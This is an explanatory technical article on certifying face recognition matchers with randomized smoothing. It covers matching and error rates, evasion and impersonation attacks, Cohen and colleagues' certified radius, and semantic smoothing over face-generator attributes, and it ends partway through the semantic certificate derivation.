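# Randomized smoothing certificates for face recognition: round and shaped noise, and what a certified radius tells you about a matcher

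## How a face matcher decides, and what it means to certify a decision

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in images, either to find out who someone is or to check that they are who they claim to be. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, and police forces use it to search collections of mugshots. Today's systems are neural networks, and someone can change a neural network's answer by altering an image slightly in the right way.

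A robustness certificate addresses that weakness with a mathematical guarantee that no alteration up to a given size will change the decision on a particular image. Randomized smoothing can provide such a guarantee, with a small chance of error, by taking the average or majority decision over many noisy copies of the image. Researchers have tried it on faces using noise spread equally over every direction in which an image can change, and using noise confined to changes a person would recognize, such as a turned head or a pair of glasses.

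A certificate always covers some particular decision, so the place to begin is how a face recognition system, or matcher, makes one.

### From photograph to score

Suppose Ana logs in to her bank by holding her phone up to her face. The new photograph is called the probe. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes what happens next. A detector finds the face in the photograph, and an alignment step rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are always in the same places. A neural network then converts the aligned crop into a list of numbers called the embedding. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports that the crop is often 112 by 112 pixels and that modern embeddings often have 512 numbers.

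When Ana opened her account, the bank put an earlier photograph of her through the same steps and stored the resulting embedding as her template. The templates of all the customers make up the gallery.

To compare the probe with a template, the matcher usually scales every embedding to length one, which places it on the surface of a sphere, and then computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For vectors of length one, the cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For example, with two numbers instead of 512, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the template with the highest cosine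 similarity to the probe is also the nearest.

Two photographs of Ana land close together because engineers train the network to sort photographs among a fixed set of people, about two million in the largest set that Kim and colleagues list. The better training methods add a margin, so the right person must come out ahead even after a penalty on the angle. Ana was not in the training set, but the bank uses the embedding in the hope that a network that separates two million strangers will also separate its customers.

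Scores have no common scale, incidentally. Grother reports a strong match at 6,803.72 from one vendor's algorithm and at 0.4118 from another's.

### Naming a person, or checking a claim

In an invented example, Ana's probe scores 0.62 against her own template, 0.55 against Ben's and 0.10 against Chloe's. The matcher's decision depends on which question we ask.

In identification with a closed gallery, the matcher treats every probe as showing an enrolled person and returns the name with the highest score, here Ana. It uses no threshold, so it returns a name even for a stranger. Investigators use a version of this when they ask for, say, the eight best candidates regardless of score and review them by eye.

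If the person may not be in the gallery, as with a watchlist, the matcher has to be able to reject them, so it returns the top name only when that name's score reaches a threshold T. The matcher still returns Ana at T = 0.60 but returns nobody at T = 0.65. Kim and colleagues call this open search.

Ana's bank uses verification. She claims to be Ana, and the matcher compares her probe with Ana's template alone and checks the score against T.

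Different changes in the scores can make each of these decisions wrong. Suppose new glasses lower Ana's score to 0.54 while Ben's stays at 0.55. The closed search now names Ben, but verification with T = 0.50 still lets Ana in. If poor light instead lowers Ana's score to 0.48 and Ben's to 0.40, the closed search correctly names Ana, but the bank turns her away. So a guarantee that the top name will not change does not guarantee the login result, and vice versa.

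The closed search also depends on who else is enrolled, whereas verifying Ana does not involve Ben's template. Kim and colleagues searched a gallery of 202 people using probes from surveillance footage, then added 10,000 outsiders to the gallery. The share of probes for which the right name came first fell from 62.0% to 48.4%, even though the probes were the same. Adding a template can shrink the set of images matched to an existing template but never enlarge it, so a certificate for a closed search is specific to the gallery used to compute it.

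### Two error rates and one threshold

Someone has to choose T, and Grother treats the choice as a policy of the system's owner. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above T. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that score below T. Take twenty invented comparisons:

- same person: 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51, 0.44, 0.29
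- different people: 0.38, 0.26, 0.18, 0.12, 0.09, 0.05, 0.02, 0.00, −0.03, −0.08

| Threshold T | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.35 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.45 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No threshold gets all twenty right. As NIST notes in an annex on demographic effects, raising the threshold far enough drives the false match rate to 0 and the false non-match rate to 1. At that point the matcher refuses everyone, both impostors and genuine users.

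Testers usually fix the false match rate at a very low value and compare matchers on the false non-match rate, the share of genuine pairs rejected. On IJB-C, a difficult benchmark of stills and video frames, the best published models accept about 98% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in ten thousand, according to Kim and colleagues. NIST runs an ongoing test of one-to-one verification on mugshots and border photographs, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports the standings in a 2026 edition by false non-match rate.

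Apple claims a false match rate of one in a million for Face ID, which is very strict for a phone. At a threshold with that rate, a search through 12 million templates would put about 12 wrong people above the threshold for every probe. This is why NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) gives identification error rates as functions of the number of people enrolled as well as of T. The estimate of 12 assumes that the rate is the same for everybody, which is false. At a single fixed threshold, one algorithm in Grother's slides had false match rates for pairs of young men from the same region that ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region.

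### Evasion and impersonation

Error rates like these describe photographs that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker chooses the photograph. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) distinguish two aims in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. In an evasion attack, the attacker pushes a genuine score below the threshold so that the matcher misses the right person. Their example is a legitimate user whom the system locks out, while Grother's is someone who does not want a search to find their own earlier enrolment. In an impersonation attack, the attacker pushes an impostor's score above the threshold so that the matcher accepts the wrong person.

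Impersonation seems harder than evasion, since the attacker must reach a particular template rather than just move away from one. Tremoço and colleagues ran a competition whose results mostly support this. They tested four submitted matchers with 44,000 evasion and 220,000 impersonation attempts. Two of the attack algorithms attempted both, and against three of the matchers they succeeded about half as often at impersonation as at evasion. Against the fourth, they did slightly better at impersonation, but that matcher also performed poorly on clean images.

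### The size of a change

"No small change will flip the decision" means nothing until someone says what small is. The usual measure for images is the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length extended to many dimensions. Write the change as a list of numbers δ, one for each colour value in the image. Then

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).

A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has d = 37,632 values, each between 0 and 1. Brightening every value by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, gives a change of length 0.01 × √37,632 ≈ 1.9. Darkening a strip over the eyes, as sunglasses would, by lowering each colour value of 480 pixels by 0.5 gives a change of length about 19. That is ten times as large, even though people put on sunglasses every day. The images that can be reached by changes shorter than R form a ball of radius R around the original image.

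Smoothing certificates also use the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Its standard deviation σ sets its width, and about 68% of draws fall within one σ of the mean. The cumulative distribution function Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and σ = 1 is at or below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977.

Φ, the standard normal CDF, converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If a score lies 0.15 above its threshold and we add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to it, the score stays above the threshold with probability Φ(0.15/0.1) = Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.933. Conversely, if we know only σ and that 93.3% of the noisy trials pass, we can compute Φ⁻¹(0.933) ≈ 1.5 and conclude that the score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 above the threshold. Randomized smoothing uses a similar step, but adds the noise to the image instead of the score.

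The matcher therefore has to work on noisy faces. Current systems cope with much natural variation. Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people, and algorithms in 2026 still ranked it first when the search photograph showed him in full profile, though this is one man's face and not a rate. Noise can be harder for them. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 open models and three commercial services. Tencent's service judged 99.8% of clean pairs correctly, but after light Gaussian noise it found no face in 48.9% of the images. Those failures occurred in the face detector, before any embedding was computed.

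### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

For a given matcher, image and decision, r\* is the length of the shortest change to the image that flips the decision. For a large network, nobody can compute r\* exactly in practice, because the change may point in any direction in a space of 37,632 dimensions. But it is possible to find upper and lower bounds on r\*.

An attacker who finds a change of length a that flips the decision has shown that r\* is at most a. A certificate of radius R shows that no change shorter than R flips the decision, so r\* is at least R. With invented numbers:

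```
0               0.8       1.3             2.1
|---------------|---------|---------------|-------->  length of change (ℓ2)
                R         r*              a

R  = certified radius (lower bound)
r* = true distance to the nearest change of decision
a  = smallest successful attack found (upper bound)
```

An operator who has both results knows only that r\* lies between 0.8 and 2.1. Every change of length 0.5 or 1.0 is harmless, but the proof covers only those of length 0.5. Some changes longer than 1.3 flip the decision, though most may do nothing, because only some directions cause a flip. A better attack would lower a and a tighter proof would raise R, but neither value can pass r\*.

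An attack that fails leaves the number line unchanged. The winning matcher in the competition blurred each image before computing the embedding. One attack algorithm, which uses a network's gradients to decide how to alter an image, evaded it in only 14.0% of attempts. A second gradient method, which works in small patches, succeeded in 40.6% of attempts, and a plain grid of black lines across the face succeeded in 71.1%. Someone who had tried only the first attack might have called the matcher fairly safe. The grid is a large and obvious alteration, so its success is poor evidence about small ones. The 14.0% figure is also weak evidence, because Tremoço and colleagues computed the gradient attacks on a different network, an openly available ArcFace model, and relied on them to carry over. An attacker with access to the winning matcher itself might have done much better.

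A missing certificate is just as uninformative, because the proof technique may be too crude for the matcher or the computation may have stopped too early. In the drawing, R could fall to 0 while r\* stayed at 1.3, and Ana's login would be no easier to break.

A certificate guarantees only that the matcher's decision stays the same within the certified radius, however large that radius is. If the matcher mistakes Ben for Ana, the certificate guarantees that it will keep doing so under every change to Ben's photograph within that radius. A matcher that accepts everybody would have an infinite radius on every probe, so a certified radius should count in a matcher's favour only on faces that it also recognizes correctly.

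## The certificate from equal noise in every direction

Randomized smoothing builds a second model from the original network by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image. It does not try to find r\* for the original network. Gaussian noise limits how fast the vote can shift as the image changes, and the guarantee for the second model follows from that limit. Lécuyer and colleagues used this idea to get the first robustness guarantee on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, but their radius was smaller than it needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote, and later work builds on their theorem.

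### Replacing a decision with a vote

Suppose Ana's bank runs a closed search over a fixed list of customers. The base model f takes an image x and returns one name. It computes the name from embeddings and cosine similarities, but what follows does not depend on this.

Now add noise ε to the image by drawing, for each of its 37,632 colour values, an independent number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Noise of this kind is isotropic, meaning that it has the same width in every direction. The smoothed model g returns the name that f would return most often over all possible draws:

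g(x) = the name c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

N(0, σ²I) denotes isotropic Gaussian noise. pA is the probability that f returns the winning name for a noisy copy, and pB is the probability that it returns the runner-up. If f returns Ana for 80% of the noisy copies, Ben for 10% and other customers for the rest, then g returns Ana, with pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1.

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same name for every image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

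R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.5, these votes give R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53. The radius grows with the noise level and with the winner's lead. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design.

### The worst possible base model

The proof is easiest to follow with only two names on the list, Ana and Ben. Say σ = 0.5 and f returns Ana for 93.3% of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. We need to find how low this can push Ana's share of the votes.

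That depends on f, and all we know about f is the 93.3%. So imagine an opponent who may redesign f at will, as long as Ana keeps 93.3% of the noise around x. The opponent has 6.7% to give to Ben and wants it to capture as much as possible of the noise around x + δ. The best points to give away are those that are much likelier under the shifted noise than under the original noise. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

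exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and grows with that distance. The opponent therefore gives Ben everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ and leaves Ana the half-space on the near side. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, makes this step rigorous.)

Only distance along δ now matters. Since Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.933, the boundary lies 1.5 standard deviations from x, at 0.75.

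```
x                    x+δ        boundary
|---------------------|----------|------------->  distance along δ
0                    0.5        0.75
         f returns Ana           |  f returns Ben
```

A change of length 0.5 leaves the boundary 0.25 away, or half a standard deviation, so Ana still gets Φ(0.5) ≈ 69% of the votes. At 0.75 the noise is centered on the boundary and the vote is tied. No other f with the same 93.3% can give Ana fewer votes after a change of the same length, so every change shorter than 0.75 is safe. For two names, the general formula for the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

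On a longer list, the opponent also wants to raise Ben's share as fast as possible. A change of length σ can lower Φ⁻¹ of Ana's share by at most 1 and raise Φ⁻¹ of Ben's share by at most 1. The gap between Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) therefore closes by at most 2 for each σ, which is why the theorem has a factor of one half.

The half-space also shows that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from pA and pB alone. For any change longer than R, there is a base model with these probabilities whose smoothed version changes its decision. Ana's matcher is unlikely to be that base model, so the true distance r\* for g is probably larger than R. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the radius is exact for linear base models, whose boundaries are flat, but is not guaranteed to be exact for other models.

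### Certifying one photograph

For a neural network, pA has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Run a small batch of noisy copies through f, say 100, and take the most common name as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh, larger batch of n copies and count how many return the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA, which is a number that exceeds the true pA with probability at most α.
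4. Set pB to at most 1 minus the lower bound, because all the other names together share what is left.
5. If the lower bound is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise report the candidate and the radius.

The second batch has to be fresh because the name that won the first count was probably a little lucky, so its share of that batch would tend to be too high. Step 4 simplifies the radius to σ times Φ⁻¹ of the lower bound, as with two names, because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

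Suppose σ = 0.5, n = 10,000, α = 0.001, and 9,900 of the copies return Ana. Step 3 usually uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which *RRISE* (2026) also describes. This is the value of pA at which a count of 9,900 or more would have a probability of exactly 0.001, here about 0.9865. The radius is then 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9865) ≈ 0.5 × 2.21 ≈ 1.1. Using the raw share of 0.99 would have given 1.16, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by about 5%. If only 5,100 copies had returned Ana, the bound would have been about 0.49 and the algorithm would have abstained, even though most copies returned Ana.

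When the list of names is long, step 4 can certify much less than the theorem allows. Suppose noise makes f scatter its votes over many lookalikes, so that Ana gets 45% and nobody else gets more than 15%. The theorem gives a radius of 0.46σ, but the algorithm abstains because 45% is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes the same point and recommends estimating both probabilities, especially at high noise levels, where votes scatter most. The bank would then also need upper bounds on Ben's share and everyone else's, with a total error of at most α.

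### The limit set by sampling

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If the matcher returns Ana for all n copies, pA might still be slightly below 1. The chance of n agreements is pA to the power n, so the lowest value of pA consistent with the sample is α^(1/n). For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, that is 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) ≈ 3.2. So R is at most about 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Even a matcher that returns Ana for every image, and so has an infinite true radius, would get a certified radius of only 1.6 at these settings.

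The table gives the certified radius for several sample sizes, all at α = 0.001 and all computed here from the formulas above.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% return Ana | Radius if all return Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |

When 99% of the noisy copies agree, the radius approaches 2.33σ, and using more than 10,000 copies adds little. When all of them agree, the radius keeps growing, but very slowly, and reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies. Graphs of certified accuracy, the share of test images that are recognized correctly and certified to a given radius, therefore drop abruptly to zero at the largest radius the number of copies allows. The drop does not show where attacks begin to succeed.

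The limit also distorts the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over a test set with misrecognized images counted as zero. Easy images reach the limit, so a larger sample can raise the average without any change to the model. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that ACR comparisons depend strongly on the number of samples. They also proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR, and found that training methods that raised ACR made models consistently less robust on hard images.

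### Where chance comes in

The theorem itself involves no chance of error. If the true pA is at least 0.9865, no change shorter than 1.1 alters the answer of g, however an attacker chooses it and however many they try. The estimate of pA can be wrong, though. In at most one run in a thousand, so many of the noisy copies happen to be labelled Ana that the lower bound exceeds the true pA, and the reported radius may then be too large. This failure probability applies to each run, so an operator who certifies the same photograph ten times and keeps the largest radius could be wrong with a probability of up to 1%.

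Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even a 0.1% failure probability makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more noisy copies. The increase seems smaller than they suggest. When all copies agree, the number needed for a given radius is proportional to ln(1/α), so lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. In the example with 9,900 votes out of 10,000, if α is set to one in a million and the sample stays the same, the radius falls from 1.11 to 1.08. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

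The model g is a vote over infinitely many noise draws, but at login the bank can only run a finite number. Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm returns the winner of this finite vote if its lead over the runner-up passes a statistical test, and otherwise abstains. It returns a name other than g's with probability at most α. But an attacker can stay inside the certified radius and push Ana's share of the vote down to just over one half, where the algorithm will usually abstain. Ana is then locked out even though her certificate is valid.

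Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a chosen margin. In the example, Ana's share stays above 60% for all changes shorter than 0.98, so a vote of 1,000 noisy copies would almost always recognize her. Abstention is uncommon without an attacker. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, their algorithm abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

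### The guarantee belongs to the vote

A bank that certifies Ana's photograph x and then lets the original network f decide her login has no guarantee, because the certificate applies only to the vote over noisy copies. In 37,632 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length close to 0.5 × √37,632 ≈ 97, so almost every noisy copy lies about 97 away from x, while the certified radius is 1.1. If f returned Ben for x and for every image within 1.1 of it, the vote would still go to Ana by the same margin.

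So the bank has to run the vote at every login, passing each noisy copy through the network. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a vote of 100 copies of an ImageNet photograph and 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000 copies. At that rate, as *RRISE* notes, certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims a speed-up of nearly ten times from a formula based on a locally linear approximation of the network. The theorem holds only if the number used for pA is a true lower bound, so such a formula has to allow for its approximation error.

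### More noise, larger radius, worse recognition

For a given pA, R is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides more of the face, which lowers pA. Suppose Ana's share of the votes is 99% at σ = 0.25, 95% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. Ignoring sampling error, her radius rises from 0.58 to 0.82, then falls to 0.52.

Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet that adding more noise made larger certified radii possible but lowered accuracy. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed model classified 67% of images correctly and certified 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it classified 57% correctly and certified 37% at radius 1. With σ = 1, it classified 44% correctly and certified 12% at radius 3.

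Recognition gets worse partly because averaging erases small regions. If the images that f matches to Ana form a narrow region surrounded by Ben's, wide noise centred on Ana's photograph falls mostly in Ben's region, and g returns Ben. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows for simple shapes that as σ increases, the certified radius rises and then falls to zero, reaching zero at a smaller σ for narrower regions. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, found that above a certain noise level, a model trained on noisy images may be unable to fit even its training set, because the noisy versions of different examples overlap too much.

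Different photographs do best with different amounts of noise, but choosing σ separately for each one can invalidate the certificate, because the theorem compares g at x with g at x + δ for the same σ. If the attacker's altered photograph leads the system to choose another σ, a different smoothed model makes the decision. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. One smoothed model picks σ and certifies a radius within which its pick stays the same, and another recognizes the image with that σ and certifies a radius for the result. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the failure probabilities add up. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy over earlier methods by a relative 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, it added about 60% to the computation.

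### Teaching a network to see through noise

An ordinary network does badly in the vote because it was not trained on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues note that at moderate σ, the distributions of natural images and their noisy versions hardly overlap. Face systems have the same weakness, and the commercial service failed to find nearly half of all faces under light noise. Ana loses a vote for every noisy copy in which f finds no face. The theorem still applies to such a matcher, but the algorithm will mostly abstain or certify a wrong answer.

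Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base model on images with Gaussian noise at the same σ as in the vote. Gao and colleagues confirmed in experiments that smoothing is ineffective without this step.

The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an existing network and treat the pair as the base model f. The proof does not change, because the theorem makes no assumptions about f. Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise, and ran it for a single step on each copy. Its output differs slightly from the original picture, and Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, showed that the difference grows with σ. They retrained the classifier on denoised images, choosing the noise to make its errors as large as possible. In a face matcher,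 the denoiser could produce a convincing face with somebody else's features.

The table shows progress on ImageNet as the percentage of test images certified at each radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues report the results in the last three rows.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser, existing classifier | 62 | 54 | 30 |
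| Diffusion denoiser, classifier retrained on its output | 68 | 59 | 39 |
| Same, with retraining on the hardest noise (2025) | 74 | 64 | 40 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, compared with 500 in 2019, so each of their figures has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. The gain since 2019 is well beyond that margin, but the gain from 68% to 74% is only six images and falls within it.

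Smoothing still certifies far more images than the main deterministic alternative. Hu and colleagues build networks whose output provably cannot change faster than the input, so a single pass gives a certificate with no failure probability. Their largest model, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1, against 64% for the best smoothed model in the table. The comparison is not quite fair, since the smoothed model relies on a large pretrained denoiser. An operator who cannot accept smoothing's failure probability or its thousands of passes per photograph has to settle for lower certified accuracy.

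### What the radius means in pixels

The formula for R does not include the number of pixels, but a radius of 1.1 has to cover the combined change to all 37,632 colour values of Ana's photograph. If the change is spread evenly, each value can change by 1.1/√37,632 ≈ 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The faint brightening in the earlier example has a length of 1.9, so it is outside the certificate. Li and colleagues report that certified radii are similar for small and large images, so the guaranteed change per value shrinks towards zero as images grow.

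Cohen and colleagues reply, correctly, that larger images tolerate more noise. If the bank doubles the width and height of the crop, each old pixel becomes four new ones, and averaging those four halves the noise. The face is then as visible at σ = 1 as it was at σ = 0.5, so the radius can double. But the same visible alteration now changes four times as many values, so its length doubles too, and the larger radius covers the same visible alterations as before.

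*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem by Wu and colleagues that limits the radius for any base model. The limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a share pA of the noise, where d is the number of values in the image. If σ stays fixed as the image grows, the ball's radius grows in proportion to √d, so the limit stays close to 5σ. The paper describes the limit as shrinking in proportion to 1/√d, but it shrinks only if σ has to decrease. That happens when the region that f matches to Ana does not grow with the image. If f returned Ana only within a distance of 50 from her photograph, σ would have to stay below about 50/√37,632 ≈ 0.26 for most of the noise to fall inside, and below half that with four times as many pixels.

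Two methods partly overcome these limits. Xia and colleagues split an image into two interleaved halves, smooth each separately and add up the votes. If the vote for Ana is as strong on each half as it was on the whole image, the radius grows by a factor of √2, though each half contains less of the face to classify from. Li and colleagues sample a second noise distribution to learn more about where f makes errors, which rules out some of the worst-case base models. If f makes no errors on a fixed share of the shortest noise draws, they can prove a radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. For Ana's crop, that expression equals 3.9σ, not much more than the 3.2σ from a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies.

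Neither method comes close to covering an everyday change of appearance. In the earlier example, the change made by the sunglasses had a length of about 19. To certify that radius with 10,000 copies, the bank would need a unanimous vote and σ of at least 19/3.2 ≈ 6. The noise would then have a standard deviation six times the range from black to white, and no matcher could recognize Ana through it. Certifying against a change like this requires randomly varying the glasses themselves instead of adding noise to each pixel.

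## Noise confined to facial attributes and shaped to their limits

To vary the glasses themselves, a smoothing method has to redraw Ana's face with and without them. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) did this with a face generator in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*. They added noise to five numbers that control the pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses of a generated face, and could give each number its own noise width. The resulting certificate covers a range of head turns and smiles instead of colour values.

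### Why a larger pixel ball would not help

A slight turn of the head changes the pixels as much as the sunglasses did. Alignment cannot undo a turn to the side, so the outline of Ana's nose and the shadows on her cheeks move. If a third of the colour values change by 0.2 each, the change has a length of 0.2 × √12,544 = 22.4.

Large but ordinary changes to an image can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *TSS*, which presents a method for certifying against transformations such as rotation and blur, Li, Weber and colleagues found that changing brightness at random by up to 40% lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

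If someone certified a pixel radius of 22.4, the ball would contain Ana with her head turned, but it would also contain Ana with the middle of Ben's face. Replacing 3,000 pixels around her eyes, nose and mouth with Ben's, at a difference of 0.2 per colour value, is a change of length 0.2 × √9,000 ≈ 19. A matcher that returned Ana for every image in that ball would not be using most of what distinguishes her from Ben. Pixel certificates are too small, but enlarging them would not be enough, because no pixel radius separates changes that leave the person the same from changes that do not.

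Li, Weber and colleagues also note that a few parameters can describe such a change, for example one angle for a rotation. A head turn has no equally simple formula, because it reveals parts of the face that were hidden before, and a generator has to supply them.

### Five directions in a face generator

StyleGAN's generator G is a neural network that turns a latent code w, a list of 512 numbers, into a realistic image of a face, G(w). InterFaceGAN finds directions in the space of latent codes that each change one attribute of the face, such as the angle of the head or the presence of glasses.

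Pérez and colleagues took the five directions that InterFaceGAN provides. Each is a list of 512 numbers with length one, and stacking them gives a matrix V with 5 rows and 512 columns. A change to the face is then a list δ of five numbers, one for each attribute, and the changed face is

G(w + Vᵀδ), where Vᵀδ = δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + δ₃v₃ + δ₄v₄ + δ₅v₅.

With the attributes in the order pose, age, gender, smile, eyeglasses, δ = (0.3, 0, 0, 0.4, 0) moves the latent code by 0.3 along the pose direction and 0.4 along the smile direction. The codes that can be reached from Ana's by varying δ form a five-dimensional slice of the latent space, called the semantic subspace.

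Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the directions are still somewhat entangled, so a step along one can also alter another attribute. The directions may also not be at right angles. If the pose and smile directions had a cosine of 0.5, the step above would move the latent code by 0.61 instead of 0.5. The certificate stays valid because it measures δ itself, but its "pose" means whatever changes along the pose direction, which may include other attributes.

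The units are also hard to interpret because the generator is not linear. The same step of 0.3 may turn one head further than another, so there is no fixed conversion into degrees.

### How far each attribute may move

A large enough step along any of these directions produces a different person. Pérez and colleagues therefore gave each attribute a budget ε, the furthest it may move in either direction on its own: 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile.

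These five budgets limit each attribute separately, so another rule has to define which combined changes are acceptable. The simplest rule would accept any combination in which each attribute stays within its own budget, which gives a five-dimensional box, but Pérez and colleagues used an ellipsoid. They wanted it centred on the original face and reaching exactly as far along each attribute as the budget allows, so its surface has to pass through ten points, two for each attribute.

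An ellipsoid centred on the original face has the form δᵀMδ ≤ 1, where M is a symmetric 5 by 5 matrix. Putting the point (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) on the surface requires M₁₁ × 0.5² = 1, so M₁₁ = 1/0.5² = 4. The other four budgets fix the rest of the diagonal in the same way. The entries off the diagonal are still free, and they tilt the ellipsoid. But a tilted ellipsoid through the same ten points extends past one of the budgets somewhere, and it also has a larger volume. Pérez and colleagues asked for the smallest volume, which makes all the off-diagonal entries zero:

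M = diag(1/ε₁², …, 1/ε₅²) = diag(4, 4, 25, 1.5625, 4).

The identity-preserving region is then the set of changes for which

(δ₁/0.5)² + (δ₂/0.5)² + (δ₃/0.2)² + (δ₄/0.8)² + (δ₅/0.5)² ≤ 1.

Each term is the square of the fraction of its budget that an attribute has used. A pose change of 0.3 with a smile change of 0.4 gives 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, which is inside the ellipsoid. If Ana also puts on glasses, at a change of 0.35, that adds 0.49 and takes her outside, even though no single attribute has exceeded its budget. The ellipsoid fills only about 16% of the box, so it counts fewer heavily changed faces as the same person. It is also a weaker test of the matcher, because someone who smiles, turns her head and puts on glasses at the same time may fall outside the region the matcher is supposed to handle.

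These results all depend on the five budgets, which Pérez and colleagues chose by eye. After extensively exploring the generator's output, they settled on values at which the faces were of high quality and "arguably" still showed the original person. This is a reasonable way to start, but it relies on their judgment rather than a measurement. A panel of strangers judging pairs of faces might have chosen other values. The same five budgets also apply to every face, whether or not its owner is easily mistaken for someone else.

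Pérez and colleagues say that the region might not be the tightest one. When they inspected altered faces from inside it, most seemed to keep the identity, but some did not. The failures tended to involve children, or original faces that already had visible defects from the generator.

### Averaging over variants of a face

The base model is now the generator followed by the matcher, F(w) = f(G(w)). It takes a latent code and returns a probability for each identity on a fixed list. The smoothed model averages F over random variants of the face:

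g(w, p) = the average of F(w + Vᵀ(p + z)), where z ~ N(0, Σ).

The noise z is a list of five random numbers, and ε now stands for the budgets. The covariance matrix Σ sets how wide the noise is for each attribute. The noise is centred at p, so p = 0 gives the original face and p = δ gives the face changed by δ. The smoothed model returns the identity with the highest average probability. If F puts all its probability on one identity for each noisy face, an identity's average probability is its share of the votes, as before.

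Let pA be the average for the winning identity and pB the average for the runner-up at p. Pérez and colleagues state that the winner stays the same at p + δ for every δ that satisfies

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

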